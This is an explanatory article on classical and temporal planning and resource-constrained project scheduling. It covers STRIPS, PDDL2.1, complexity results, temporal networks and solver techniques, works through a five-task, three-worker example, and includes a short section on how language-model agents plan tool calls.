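# Scheduling with durations and shared resources: the classical planning problem and how language-model agents handle it

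## Plans in which actions take time and share resources

Planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies which actions will achieve a goal. Scheduling has its roots in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, fleets and projects. It studies when each piece of work should happen and which people or machines should do it. Most real undertakings need both. To build a house or turn an aircraft round at its gate, somebody has to decide what to do and schedule tasks that last for minutes or weeks, can overlap, and need the same few crews and vehicles. Programs built on language models, the technology behind chatbots, now attempt this kind of work too, and researchers in both fields described many of their difficulties decades ago.

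### Classical planning

The simplest kind of planning leaves out time. Its standard form comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a program for a robot that moved about and pushed boxes. STRIPS represented the robot's surroundings as a collection of logical statements, such as the location of each box. Each action the robot could take became an operator with preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the statements the action adds to the collection or deletes from it. For example, to push a box from one place to another, the robot has to be where the box is, and the push replaces the box's old location in the collection with the new one. A plan is a sequence of operators that turns the initial collection into one in which the goal is true, for instance that some box is at place b.

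*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) gives an example small enough to write out in full. A person is inside or outside a house, has the keys or doesn't, and the door is locked or open. These three yes-or-no facts make eight possible states. The person starts inside without the keys, with the door locked, and the goal is to be outside with the keys. Opening the door requires the keys, so one plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave.

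Planning of this kind, which researchers call classical planning, relies on strong simplifying assumptions. Aiello and Georgievski list them: the number of possible states is finite, the planner starts with complete knowledge of the situation, every action has exactly one possible outcome, only the plan's actions change anything, a plan either reaches the goal or fails, a plan is an ordered sequence, and time is not represented. In the household example, this means that no flatmate can take the keys while the person is at the door, the lock never jams, and neither getting the keys nor opening the door takes any time.

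In return, a program can finish planning before it acts. If the starting point and the result of every action are certain, it can work out the situation after any sequence of actions without performing them. Nilsson and Fikes separated planning from acting for this reason. Applying an operator changes only the program's description of the world, and a separate routine later makes the robot move. They also greatly reduced computation by having each operator name only the facts it changes, while the program carries over every other fact unchanged. This works well as long as no one else is changing the world.

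### What durations and shared capacity add

Classical planning left out too much for spacecraft operations. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling*, a 1999 survey by Smith, Frank and Jónsson at NASA's Ames Research Center, points out that the STRIPS notation cannot express that turning a spacecraft burns fuel, that taking an image uses power and data storage, or that a goal has a deadline. STRIPS actions are instantaneous, so two actions can never overlap and no outside event can happen during one.

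*Understanding Real-World AI Planning Domains* (2023) defines temporal planning as planning that gives actions durations and accounts for how they interact in time. A plan is then a set of steps, each with a start time, rather than just a sequence. Its length, called the makespan, is the time from the start of the first step to the end of the last. The description of the world at any moment must also include which actions are still running and when they began.

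Giving actions durations does not by itself make overlap necessary for reaching a goal. In *When is Temporal Planning Really Temporal?* (2007), Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues studied problems in which each action needs its preconditions for its whole length and produces all its effects at the end. They proved that any plan with overlapping actions can then be rearranged into one that performs one action at a time and still works. A program can therefore ignore the durations, find a sequence as a classical planner would, and then shorten the plan by moving each action to the earliest time at which everything it depends on is in place.

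Other problems have no solution unless actions overlap, a property that Cushing, Kambhampati and colleagues named required concurrency. Another of their papers, *Evaluating Temporal Planning Domains*, gives a simple example. A kiln fires for 20 minutes at a time, and a pot bakes only while the kiln is firing, so the baking has to start and finish within the firing. If the two actions happen one after the other, in either order, the pot doesn't get baked. Ventilating a room while somebody paints in it is similar.

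Much of the apparent progress in planning with time had been progress in classical planning. The same paper examined the temporal problems from the 2002, 2004 and 2006 International Planning Competition, the main contest for planning programs. Once some modelling errors were corrected, none of the problem types required actions to overlap. The program that won in 2004 and 2006 returned "no solution" on a small example that does require overlap, taken from the specification of the contest's own language.

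Shared capacity, by contrast, forbids overlap. A renewable resource, such as a machine or a team of painters, is free again when the task that occupied it ends. A consumable resource, such as money, fuel or paint, is gone once used. Some resources fall between the two. Smith and colleagues describe a spacecraft whose power is restored at a rate that depends on which way its solar panels face.

Limited capacity also links otherwise unrelated tasks. A wall on one house and a roof on another can be built in either order, but if each job needs two carpenters and the firm employs three, the jobs cannot overlap, and a delay on the wall can delay the roof. To find such conflicts, a planner has to add up the resources used by all running tasks at each moment. Checking tasks in pairs is not enough, because any two of three tasks may fit within capacity while all three together exceed it.

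### Planning versus scheduling

Smith and colleagues prefer the definition of scheduling in two operations-research textbooks, which is assigning limited resources to tasks over time to optimise one or more objectives. They call the usual distinction, that planning chooses the actions and scheduling puts given actions in order, an unfortunate trivialisation of scheduling. A scheduler may also have choices to make besides the order. For example, a workshop can drill or punch a hole, using different machines at different costs, and some tasks need a set-up step while others don't.

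They distinguish scheduling from planning by the scope of the choices. In a scheduling problem, the tasks are given, perhaps with a few options. In a planning problem, the number of actions needed to reach the goal is usually unknown, and each choice creates the need for others. To photograph the asteroid, the craft must point at it and have a calibrated camera, and to calibrate the camera, the craft must first point somewhere else. The best-known general scheduling problem is the resource-constrained project scheduling problem (RCPSP). It consists of tasks with durations, resources with capacities, the amount of each resource that each task needs, and rules about which tasks must finish before others start.

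Real problems usually combine planning and scheduling. Smith and colleagues open with the example of a spacecraft that has a long list of possible observations, each with its own value, and too little time for all of them. Turning towards a target can take up to 30 minutes, depending on where the craft was pointing before, so the order of the observations affects how long they take. The instruments point in different directions, so the choice of instrument also affects the turns. An instrument that has just made one observation needs no new calibration for the next, but it may need one if another instrument is used in between. The full set of tasks therefore depends on their order, which can't be settled without knowing the tasks.

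Organisations that split planning and scheduling between departments have the same problem. Engineers choose how to make a part without seeing how busy each machine is, and factory floor managers then have to fit the work in. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Integrated Planning and Scheduling* describes this as a wall between engineering and manufacturing, and explains that different plans for the same objective load the machines very differently and that the current load determines which plans are practical.

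### Five tasks and three workers

A small project shows how durations, order and capacity interact. It has five tasks and three workers, who are a renewable resource, and the aim is to finish as early as possible. All times are in hours from the start.

| Task | Duration | Workers | Must wait for | Slot in one best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | – | 0–3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | – | 0–2 |
| C | 4 | 2 | B | 3–7 |
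| D | 2 | 2 | A | 7–9 |
| E | 3 | 1 | C and D | 9–12 |

Suppose first that there are plenty of workers. Then only the waiting rules matter, and the project takes as long as its longest chain of tasks. The chain A, D, E lasts 8 hours and the chain B, C, E lasts 9, so the project takes 9 hours. A 9-hour schedule requires C to start at hour 2, as soon as B ends, while A is still running. The work then needs four people from hour 2 to hour 5, but only three are available.

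The shortest possible schedule takes 12 hours, even though the five tasks add up to 23 worker-hours, which three people could in principle finish in less than 8 hours. A, C and D each need two workers, so no two of them can run together, and they take 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 hours in total. E has to wait for C and D, and D has to wait for A, so E comes after all three and adds 3 hours. The schedule in the table achieves the 12-hour minimum.

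The only decision that matters here is the order of A, C and D. Since D must follow A, there are three possible orders. A-C-D and A-D-C both take 12 hours. C-A-D gives priority to the 9-hour chain that seemed to determine the length of the project, but it finishes at hour 14, no sooner than if the team had done all five tasks one after another. This is because C cannot start until B ends at hour 2, and two of the three workers are idle until then.

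All of these schedules except the 9-hour one are feasible, meaning that they break no constraints. A feasible schedule is optimal if no other feasible schedule is better. Smith and colleagues note that a feasible schedule is often easy to find, because the tasks can be spread over a long period. Finding a good one is much harder. The 14-hour schedule takes about 17 per cent longer than the optimal one, and this percentage is called the optimality gap. In practice, researchers often have to measure the gap against the best schedule found so far, because they don't know the true optimum.

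To check that a schedule is feasible, one goes through the waiting rules and counts the workers in each hour. Proving that it is optimal takes much more work, because it requires an argument about every possible schedule, like the one above about A, C and D. Several schedules can be optimal and still differ in useful ways. In the order A, C, D, task B has to finish by hour 3. In the order A, D, C, it can finish as late as hour 5 with the same 12-hour total, and that slack can help if B runs late.

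### Language models, tool calls and agents

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) explains that a large language model predicts what is likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this by training on vast amounts of text. It can write a schedule the same way, but nothing in that process guarantees that it has checked whether there are enough workers. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may include a count of the workers, but the model generates the count as text too, so it may be wrong.

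A tool call connects the model to something outside its own text. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's Claude documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer tells the model which tools exist and what inputs they take. The model then writes a structured request, such as one to look up a flight with a given date and destination. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Tools can fetch information missing from the training data, such as today's prices, and take actions such as sending an email or changing a record.

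Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or reaches some limit. The model can request several tool calls in one reply, so an agent's calls have the same structure as the tasks in a project. They take time, and some can run together while others must wait for an earlier call's output.

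Classical planning assumes that the planner has complete knowledge at the start, that only the planner changes the world, and that each action has one certain outcome. These assumptions seldom hold for an agent, so a tool's output can make its plan invalid. Booking a single trip can violate all three. Suppose an agent has 1,000 euros and plans to spend 400 on a flight and 500 on a hotel. It guessed the fare from its training data, and the search tool returns a fare of 600. The flight and hotel are both still available, but together they cost 1,100 euros. Even a correct price can be out of date by the time the agent tries to book, because other people are buying seats. The booking itself can also fail.

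This is why Anthropic's guide stresses that agents need "ground truth" from their surroundings at each step, such as tool call results, to judge their progress. Shared resources make it harder to see which parts of the plan a result affects. The hotel does not logically depend on the flight, but both come out of the same budget, so an agent that checks only whether the flight search succeeded will carry on to a hotel it cannot pay for. The timing of the check matters too. If the agent has only looked up the fare, it can still take the train. If it has already bought a non-refundable ticket, it has 400 euros left and can no longer follow any plan that needs more than that for the rest of the trip.

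## How the problem is written down, and how hard it is

The five-task project with three workers is a small instance of the resource-constrained project scheduling problem (RCPSP). Researchers added limited resources to project scheduling in the 1960s, when they already knew how to schedule projects under waiting rules alone. According to *Fifty years of research on resource constrained project scheduling explored* (Artigues, Hartmann and Vanhoucke, 2025), a first survey of the problem appeared in 1966, and a 1972 survey already mentioned 54 papers.

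### Start times, order and capacity

The definition takes only a few symbols. Task i has a duration dᵢ and needs rᵢₖ units of resource k for as long as it runs. The project has Rₖ units of resource k in total. A schedule gives each task a start time Sᵢ, and *Dataless Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Project Scheduling* (2025) states the two standard constraints on these start times. The waiting rules, usually called precedence constraints, apply to every pair of tasks in which i must finish before j starts:

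Sⱼ ≥ Sᵢ + dᵢ

The resource constraint applies to every resource k at every moment t, and the sum runs over the tasks in progress at t:

Σ rᵢₖ ≤ Rₖ

The aim is to find the schedule with the shortest makespan. *Petri Net Induced Heuristic Search for Resource Constrained Scheduling* (2026) follows a common convention and adds two dummy tasks that take no time and use no resources, one before all the other tasks and one after. The makespan is then the start time of the last dummy task.

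For the five-task project, the precedence constraints are S_C ≥ S_B + 2, S_D ≥ S_A + 3, S_E ≥ S_C + 4 and S_E ≥ S_D + 2. The 9-hour schedule satisfies all four and breaks only the resource constraint, during the time when A and C overlap.

To check that a schedule stays within a resource's limit at every moment, it is enough to add up the demand of the running tasks at each start time, because demand can only rise when a task starts. The largest projects in PSPLIB, the standard collection of RCPSP test problems, have 120 tasks, so they need at most 120 sums per resource.

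The precedence constraints are much easier to handle than the resource constraint. With precedence constraints alone, starting each task as soon as everything before it has finished gives an optimal schedule. The resource constraint depends on which tasks are running, which depends on the start times the scheduler is trying to find. When tasks compete for a resource, the scheduler has to decide which of them waits.

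### Job shops, modes and budgets

In a job shop, each job passes through several machines in a fixed order, and each machine can work on only one job at a time. This is an RCPSP in which every machine is a renewable resource with capacity 1. Each visit of a job to a machine is a task, and precedence constraints keep each job's tasks in order. Two tasks i and j on the same machine can't overlap, so either Sⱼ ≥ Sᵢ + dᵢ or Sᵢ ≥ Sⱼ + dⱼ must hold. Choosing one of these for every such pair leaves only precedence constraints, and the start times are then easy to compute.

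For example, suppose a tabletop needs 3 hours at the saw and then 2 at the drill, while a shelf needs 4 hours at the drill and then 1 at the saw. If the tabletop goes first at the saw and the shelf goes first at the drill, the work takes 6 hours. If either piece goes first at both machines, the work takes 10 hours. The remaining combination, with the shelf first at the saw and the tabletop first at the drill, is impossible because each piece would have to wait for the other.

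Real tasks can often be done in more than one way, so the multi-mode RCPSP gives each task a list of modes, each with its own duration and resource needs. *A2DEPT* (2026) describes this as a choice between "fast but expensive" and "slow but cheap". In the usual version, described in *A Hybrid Estimation of Distribution Algorithm with Random Walk local Search* (2014), a task must finish in the mode it started in, without interruption.

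The multi-mode problem usually includes consumable resources such as money, which need a different constraint. For workers, the sum covers only the tasks running at one moment. For money, it covers every task in its chosen mode, and the total must stay within the budget. That total depends only on which modes the planner chooses, regardless of when the tasks run.

### Actions with durations in PDDL2.1

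The RCPSP takes the list of tasks as given. Planning researchers needed a notation for problems in which the program also chooses the actions, and in 1998 Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Description Language (PDDL), which builds on STRIPS. One part of a PDDL problem describes the possible kinds of action, and the other lists the particular objects, the starting situation and the goal. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) extended the language with numbers and durations for the 2002 International Planning Competition.

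One example is a durative action (an action that takes time) for loading a truck. The first lines name its parameters (a truck, a location, a piece of cargo and a crane), which the planner fills in with particular objects. The next line sets the duration at 5 time units. The remaining lines are conditions and effects, each labeled with when it applies.

| Label | Conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
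| at start | The truck and the cargo are at the location, and the crane is empty | The crane holds the cargo, and the cargo is no longer at the location |
| over all | The truck is at the location | None allowed |
| at end | The crane is holding the cargo | The cargo is in the truck, and the crane no longer holds it |

An "over all" condition covers the time between an action's start and end but excludes both end points, so the truck may drive off at the instant the loading ends. If the truck's location were also an "at end" condition, the truck would have to leave slightly later. The crane has to hold the cargo at the end, but there is no "over all" condition on it, so the model lets the crane put the cargo down and do something else during the loading. Fox and Long point out that this allows more concurrent use of the crane. A modeller who doesn't want this has to add the "over all" condition.

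Numbers make it possible to represent shared resources. Task C from the five-task project, which takes 4 hours and two workers and must wait for B, could look like this:

```
(:durative-action do-C
  :duration (= ?duration 4)
  :condition (and (at start (done-B))
                  (at start (>= (free-workers) 2)))
  :effect (and (at start (decrease (free-workers) 2))
               (at end (increase (free-workers) 2))
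               (at end (done-C))))
```

The action takes two workers when it starts and gives them back when it ends. For a consumable resource such as money, the modeller would leave out the line that gives it back.

This version differs slightly from the RCPSP. Fox and Long adopted a rule called "no moving targets", which forbids an action from reading a value at the exact moment another action changes it. The 12-hour schedule breaks this rule when A and B start together, because each checks the number of free workers while the other reduces it. It breaks the rule again when C starts at the instant A ends and A's workers are returned. A valid PDDL2.1 plan therefore has to separate these moments by tiny gaps, so it takes slightly longer than 12 hours. The gaps have no practical importance here, but they matter for the theory.

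Simple durative actions can change a number only at the start or the end, so they can only approximate a resource that changes gradually. Fox and Long give the example of a planetary rover that recharges its battery from the sun. They recommend subtracting at the start whatever an action uses and adding at the end whatever it produces. Suppose the rover has 4 units of energy, begins to recharge, and must dig, which needs 5. Under this model it can't dig until the recharge is complete, although the real battery would reach 5 units sooner. The planner misses some workable plans but never relies on energy that hasn't arrived. PDDL2.1 also has continuous actions, in which a number changes at a given rate, but the 2002 competition left them out because planners couldn't yet handle them.

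*The Case for Durative Actions* (2003), a commentary on the language, argues that even these actions are too limited, because a modeller cannot require a condition to hold over a chosen part of an action or place an effect partway through it. Fox and Long answer that the modeller can split the action into a chain of shorter ones. For instance, if a worker must add a chemical within two minutes of starting to fill a tank, the filling can become a two-minute action followed by a longer one. Cushing and colleagues agree that such translations exist, but warn that they can slow a planner down greatly.

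### When actions have to overlap

Fox and Long also give an example in which no plan works unless two actions overlap. A person in a dark basement wants to pick up a coin and has one match. The action of striking the match lights the basement when it starts and leaves it dark when it ends, less than 5 time units later. Picking up the coin requires light, so it has to happen while the match burns. Cushing and colleagues named this property required concurrency, and the firing kiln example has the same structure.

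Their 2007 paper also proves that a planning language can express required concurrency if and only if it allows actions with a temporal gap. Roughly, an action has a temporal gap if there is no single instant at which all its preconditions and effects hold together. The match has one because it creates light at its start and removes it at its end. Without gaps, an action's duration works much like an action cost.

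A problem written in a language that allows gaps doesn't necessarily require actions to overlap. The action do-C has a gap because it checks for B at the start and records that C is done only at the end. But the crew can still reach the goal by doing A, B, C, D and E one after another in 14 hours. If the project had a 13-hour deadline, some actions would have to overlap.

### Timelines

The main alternative to describing actions is to describe how each part of a system behaves over time. *Synthesis of timeline-based planning strategies avoiding determinization* (2025) traces this approach to space operations planning, particularly Nicola Muscettola's early-1990s system HSTS, subtitled *Integrating Planning and Scheduling*.

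A spacecraft might have one timeline for where it is pointing and another for its camera. The planner divides each timeline into intervals, such as "turning", "pointing at the asteroid" or "taking a picture". Rules link the intervals. For example, any picture of the asteroid might have to lie inside an interval of pointing at it and come after a calibration on the camera's timeline. The planner first places the desired picture on the camera's timeline, without a fixed time, and then adds the intervals the rules require until no gaps or violations remain.

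This notation represents actions, states and goals all as intervals on a timeline, whether the interval is a turn, a period of pointing or a picture that somebody wants. This suits spacecraft, where it can be unclear whether "pointing at the asteroid" is something the craft does or a condition it is in. IxTeT, a planner that Malik Ghallab and colleagues developed in France in the same period, keeps named operators but describes them with events and conditions at time points. A network of constraints links these time points, for example by requiring two events to be between 5 and 10 minutes apart. The planner checks the whole network each time it adds something.

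Timelines are at least as expressive as durative actions. Gigante, Montanari and colleagues showed in *Timelines are Expressive Enough to Capture Action-Based Temporal Planning* that one can translate planning problems with durative actions into timelines. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on which describes a given system more naturally.

### How hard scheduling is

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the work of solving it grows with the size of the instance. A problem is in the class NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution. Scheduling with a deadline is in NP because checking a schedule takes only simple arithmetic. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody knows a method that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

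*Scheduling Subject to Resource Constraints* (Blazewicz, Lenstra and Rinnooy Kan, 1980) classifies which scheduling problems are hard when tasks need extra resources. It concentrates on tasks that all take one unit of time, so the difficulty can't come from differences in duration. With two identical machines and no precedence constraints, the problem is easy however many other resources there are, because a known algorithm can take all the pairs of tasks that can run together and find the largest set of pairs in which no task appears twice.

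Garey and Johnson showed in 1975 that the problem is hard even with three machines and a single extra resource. The proof uses a number puzzle called 3-Partition, where the goal is to divide a list of numbers into groups of three with equal sums. Take the numbers 26, 27, 31, 35, 39 and 42, and turn each into a one-hour task that needs that many units of a resource with capacity 100. The six tasks need 200 units in total, so they can finish in two hours only if each hour uses exactly 100. The groups 26, 35, 39 and 27, 31, 42 work, but 26, 31, 42 and 27, 35, 39 don't, because they add up to 99 and 101. A method that could quickly determine whether any such set of tasks fits the deadline would therefore also solve every 3-Partition puzzle quickly.

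This makes the RCPSP strongly NP-hard, which means it remains hard even if all the numbers in the instance are small. Some other NP-hard problems become manageable in that case, because a program can make a table of every possible total. Blazewicz and colleagues proved that, with precedence constraints, the problem is strongly NP-hard even with two machines, one-hour tasks arranged in simple chains, and a single extra resource that only one task can use at a time. They also report that a two-machine job shop with such a resource is strongly NP-hard.

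These results concern the worst case, and many instances of reasonable size can be solved in practice. But *MILP for resource-constrained scheduling*, a set of slides by Artigues from 2020 or later, lists 24 of PSPLIB's 480 instances with 60 tasks as still open, meaning that nobody had proved what their shortest schedule was. Researchers had been working on those instances since the 1990s.

### How hard temporal planning is

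Classical planning is harder still, because a plan can be enormously long. An RCPSP schedule contains one start time per task, but the shortest plan in classical planning may pass through a large share of all possible situations, and n yes-or-no facts allow 2ⁿ of them. Classical planning is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE contains all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

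Rintanen's *Complexity of Concurrent Temporal Planning* (2007) showed that adding time can make planning harder than this. In general, temporal planning is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed can grow exponentially. The cause is actions that overlap with other copies of themselves. For example, a bus company might send a bus along an hour-long route every ten minutes, in a model that doesn't tell the buses apart. Six copies of the same action are then running at once, and the planner has to remember when each began. Because a duration of a million time units takes only a few digits to write down, a short problem description can lead to a million overlapping copies. Rintanen proved that the shortest plan may then need about 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps.

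If an action can't overlap with itself, the extra difficulty disappears. The planner then needs only one countdown per action to track the time that action has left, and Rintanen gave a method that turns such problems into classical ones of similar size. He checked the temporal problems in research papers and planning competitions, and none required an action to overlap with itself. Temporal planning is also in NP, like scheduling, if the planner only looks for plans of polynomial length.

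Rintanen assumed that time moves in whole steps and that each action has one fixed duration. PDDL2.1 lets actions start at any point in continuous time and allows a range of durations. For that setting, Gigante, Micheli and colleagues (2020) showed in *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time* that the difficulty depends on whether an action can overlap with a copy of itself and on the gap required between conflicting events. Without self-overlap, the problem is still PSPACE-complete, however small the gaps. With self-overlap and a given minimum gap, it is EXPSPACE-complete. With self-overlap and gaps that only have to be greater than zero, as in the formal definition of PDDL2.1, it is undecidable, meaning no program can correctly determine in every case whether a plan exists. In that case there is no limit on how many copies of an action can start within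 an hour, and so no limit on how much memory a planner may need.

These results don't cover numeric variables. Fox and Long cite a 2002 proof by Malte Helmert that such variables make planning undecidable even without durations, because a number can grow without limit. A count of free workers doesn't cause this problem because it can only take a few values. According to *Complexity of Timeline-Based Planning over Dense Temporal Domains* (2018), planning with timelines in continuous time is also undecidable, even if the rules have a simple form.

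### When a feasible schedule always exists

Finding the best schedule for an RCPSP is hard, but finding a feasible one is easy if each task has a single mode, there are no deadlines, no task needs more of a resource than exists, and the precedence constraints contain no cycles. Repeatedly adding any task whose predecessors are already in the list gives an order in which the tasks can be run one at a time. Every task then starts after its predecessors have finished, and capacity is never exceeded because only one task runs at any moment. The schedule's length is the sum of all the durations.

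An infeasible schedule for an instance of this kind is therefore always an avoidable mistake. The share of feasible answers and the optimality gap also measure very different skills on such instances, because the one-at-a-time method always produces a feasible schedule with very little computation, but that schedule can be several times longer than necessary.

This guarantee depends on the model being simple. *An updated survey of variants and extensions* (Hartmann and Briskorn, 2022) describes the basic RCPSP as a rather stylised model whose assumptions are too narrow for many real requirements. Several common additions make it hard to find even one feasible schedule.

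Deadlines are the simplest case. If the project must end by a certain time, doing the tasks one at a time may take too long, and a feasible schedule exists exactly when the makespan can be that short. The six tasks with a two-hour deadline show why this is hard. Limits on how long one task may wait after another have a similar effect. For instance, an inspector may have to arrive within one hour of the start of a three-hour test, so the two tasks must overlap and there must be enough staff for both. *Solving the Resource Constrained Project Scheduling Problem with Generalized Precedences* (2010) notes that even deciding whether an instance of the RCPSP with such limits has a feasible schedule is NP-hard.

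Downtime can make a problem infeasible when the available time is limited. Suppose a machine is available for only two 10-hour periods, separated by downtime, and tasks can't be interrupted. Tasks of 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 hours fit, with the two 5-hour tasks in one period and the rest in the other. Five 4-hour tasks also add up to 20 hours but don't fit, because each period has room for only two of them. With many periods and many different tasks, deciding whether the tasks fit is another version of the number puzzle behind the hardness proofs. If the periods keep coming and each task fits into one of them, a feasible schedule always exists, because a task can wait for the next period.

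Consumable resources complicate scheduling only if tasks have several modes. With one mode per task, the total cost is the same in every schedule, so adding up the costs shows whether it fits the budget. With several modes and a single budget, adding up the cost of each task's cheapest mode shows whether any choice of modes fits. This check is not enough when there is a second consumable resource, because the cheapest mode may use more fuel.

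The same five numbers illustrate this. A firm has five deliveries to make, and for each one it can either pay a courier or use its own van. The courier charges 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 hundred euros, and the van burns 5, 5, 4, 3 and 3 litres of fuel. The firm has 1,000 euros and 10 litres, so even before scheduling anything, it has to split the list into two groups that each add up to 10. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is a classic NP-complete problem. Kolisch and Drexl (1997), in *Local search for nonpreemptive multi-mode resource-constrained project scheduling*, proved that deciding whether the multi-mode problem has any feasible solution is NP-complete. They also reported that the heuristics available at the time, which look for good solutions without a guarantee, failed to find any feasible schedule when resources became very tight.

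## How classical planners and schedulers find a schedule

Most scheduling programs divide the work into a hard part, deciding which task goes first when tasks compete for a resource, and an easy part, computing the resulting start times. Nearly every scheduler and temporal planner includes some version of the easy part.

### Simple temporal networks

The standard model for the easy part is the simple temporal network, which Rina Dechter, Itay Meiri and Judea Pearl introduced in 1991. It consists of time points, such as the start of a task, and limits on the difference between two time points. *On Restricted Disjunctive Temporal Problems* (2018) writes each limit in the form

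Y − X ≤ w

where X and Y are time points and w is a number. A maximum wait fits this form directly, and a minimum wait fits it with a negative number. In the five-task project, for example, C has to start at least 2 hours after B starts, so S_B − S_C ≤ −2.

Suppose the customer insists that E start within 5 hours of B's start. Three constraints then link B, C and E:

S_B − S_C ≤ −2
S_C − S_E ≤ −4
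S_E − S_B ≤ 5

Adding the three inequalities cancels every term on the left and leaves 0 ≤ −1, so no schedule can satisfy all three. If the customer allows 7 hours, the sum is 0 ≤ 1 and there is an hour to spare.

Each constraint can be drawn as an arrow from X to Y with length w. The three constraints form a negative cycle, a loop whose total length is less than zero (here, −1). A network is consistent, meaning that some set of times satisfies every constraint, exactly when it contains no negative cycle.

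The Bellman-Ford algorithm both finds the times and checks for negative cycles. It sets every time point to 0 and goes through the constraints repeatedly, moving a time point later whenever a constraint requires it. Without the customer's 5-hour rule, C moves to hour 2, D to 3 and E to 6, and then nothing else moves. These are the earliest possible start times, and they give the 9-hour schedule that ignores the number of workers. With the rule, E at hour 6 pushes B to 1, which pushes C to 3 and E to 7, which pushes B to 2, and so on without end. If anything is still moving after as many passes as there are time points, the network has a negative cycle. The work grows only in proportion to the number of time points multiplied by the number of constraints.

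According to *Hyper Temporal Networks* (2015), simple temporal networks are limited because each constraint can involve at most two time points and all the constraints must hold. A limit of three workers doesn't fit either restriction, because it applies to every running task at once and can be met in several ways. For example, if tasks A and C cannot overlap, either A goes first or C does.

Artigues and colleagues describe how to get back to a simple temporal network. They call a group of tasks a forbidden set if running them all at once would exceed some resource's capacity. A scheduler prevents this conflict by adding a precedence constraint between two tasks in the set. In the five-task project, each of the three possible orders of A, C and D adds different constraints and leaves a simple temporal network, whose earliest start times give a schedule of 12 or 14 hours, depending on the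 order. Solving the RCPSP means choosing the added constraints that give the shortest schedule.

### List scheduling

List scheduling chooses an order without searching, which is the quickest way to do it. The program goes through the tasks in a fixed order and gives each one the earliest start at which its predecessors have finished and enough workers are free for its whole duration.

| List | A | B | C | D | E | Makespan |
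|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, C, E | 0–3 | 0–2 | 5–9 | 3–5 | 9–12 | 12 |
| B, C, A, D, E | 6–9 | 0–2 | 2–6 | 9–11 | 11–14 | 14 |

The second list places C before A and so produces the 14-hour order C-A-D.

Artigues and colleagues report that at least one list always produces an optimal schedule. A scheduler can therefore search over lists instead of start times. The five-task project has only six lists that respect the precedence constraints. Five of them give 12 hours and one gives 14, so trying all six proves that 12 is the minimum. A project with 60 tasks usually has far too many lists to try them all.

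Another version of list scheduling moves forward in time. Whenever workers become free, it starts the first task on the list that is ready and fits. With the list B, C, A, D, E, this version starts A at hour 0, because C isn't ready yet, and finishes in 12 hours. Factories often use it with a dispatching rule, such as "shortest task first", in place of a written list. Its weakness is that it never leaves a machine idle to wait for a more urgent task. Suppose a machine could start a 5-hour task now, but a 1-hour task will arrive in an hour, and 10 hours of work elsewhere can't begin until that short task is done. Starting the long task at once gives a makespan of 16 hours, compared with 12 if the machine waits for the short one.

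List scheduling can do badly in the worst case. Artigues and colleagues report that with one shared resource and no precedence constraints, its schedule is never more than twice as long as the optimal one. When there are precedence constraints and at most m tasks can run at once, the guarantee weakens to m times the optimal length.

Better heuristics start from good lists and keep changing them. *A hybrid heuristic algorithm for the resource-constrained project scheduling problem* (2025) improved on the best earlier heuristic schedules for more than 50 of PSPLIB's 600 projects with 120 tasks. Its algorithm took an average of 16 seconds per project with a small search budget and 150 seconds with one ten times as large. These heuristics can't prove that no shorter schedule exists.

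### Lower bounds

To show that a schedule is optimal, a scheduler needs a lower bound, a length that every schedule must equal or exceed. A schedule whose length equals the lower bound is optimal.

For the five-task project, the total workload gives a lower bound of 8 hours when rounded up, and the longest chain of tasks gives 9. The best bound, 12, comes from finding a group of tasks no two of which can overlap, whatever the reason. Here the group is A, C, D and E. Programs find such groups by building a graph with a line between every two tasks that can't overlap, then looking for a set of tasks that are all connected to each other.

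Some conflicts only appear among three or more tasks. Sidorov (2026), in *On inferring cumulative constraints*, gives the example of a resource with capacity 7 and four tasks that need 5, 3, 2 and 4 units. The tasks needing 3, 2 and 4 units can't all run together because they need 9 in total. A technique called lifting extends this rule to the remaining task. At most one other task fits beside the task needing 5 units, so at most two of the four can run at once. This new limit can give a better bound than the original capacity limit.

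Sidorov's program finds limits like this before a solver starts, usually within a few seconds. On standard project-scheduling benchmarks, it led to five new best schedules and 25 new lower bounds, eight of which needed no search. The extra limits helped much more with proving bounds than with finding good schedules, which they sometimes slowed down.

### Propagation

Constraint programming combines the search for schedules with this kind of reasoning. A constraint programming solver keeps a list of the start times still possible for each task. For each constraint, a routine called a propagator removes start times that can't be part of any solution. Precedence constraints have simple propagators. Solvers model shared resources with the cumulative constraint, which limits the total demand of the tasks running at any moment, and the no-overlap constraint, which is for resources that handle one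 task at a time.

For example, all durations in the five-task project are whole numbers, so a solver only needs to consider whole hours. To find out whether the project can finish in 11 hours, it adds that limit and removes start times as follows.

| What the solver uses | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence constraints and the 11-hour limit | 0–3 | 0–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 | 6–8 |
| C must be running from hour 4 to 6 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 2–4 | 6 | 8 |
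| D must be running from hour 6 to 8 | 0–1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| C must be running from hour 2 to 6 | none | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

In the first row, E has to start by hour 8 to finish by hour 11, so C has to start by hour 4 and D by hour 6. The limits on A and B follow from these.

The second row applies the limit of three workers. C lasts 4 hours and starts at hour 2, 3 or 4, so it always occupies two of the workers from hour 4 to hour 6. D also needs two workers, so it can't run in those hours and can only start at hour 6. D then runs until hour 8, so C has to start at hour 2. This leaves A with no possible start time, so the project can't finish in 11 hours. This kind of reasoning is called timetabling.

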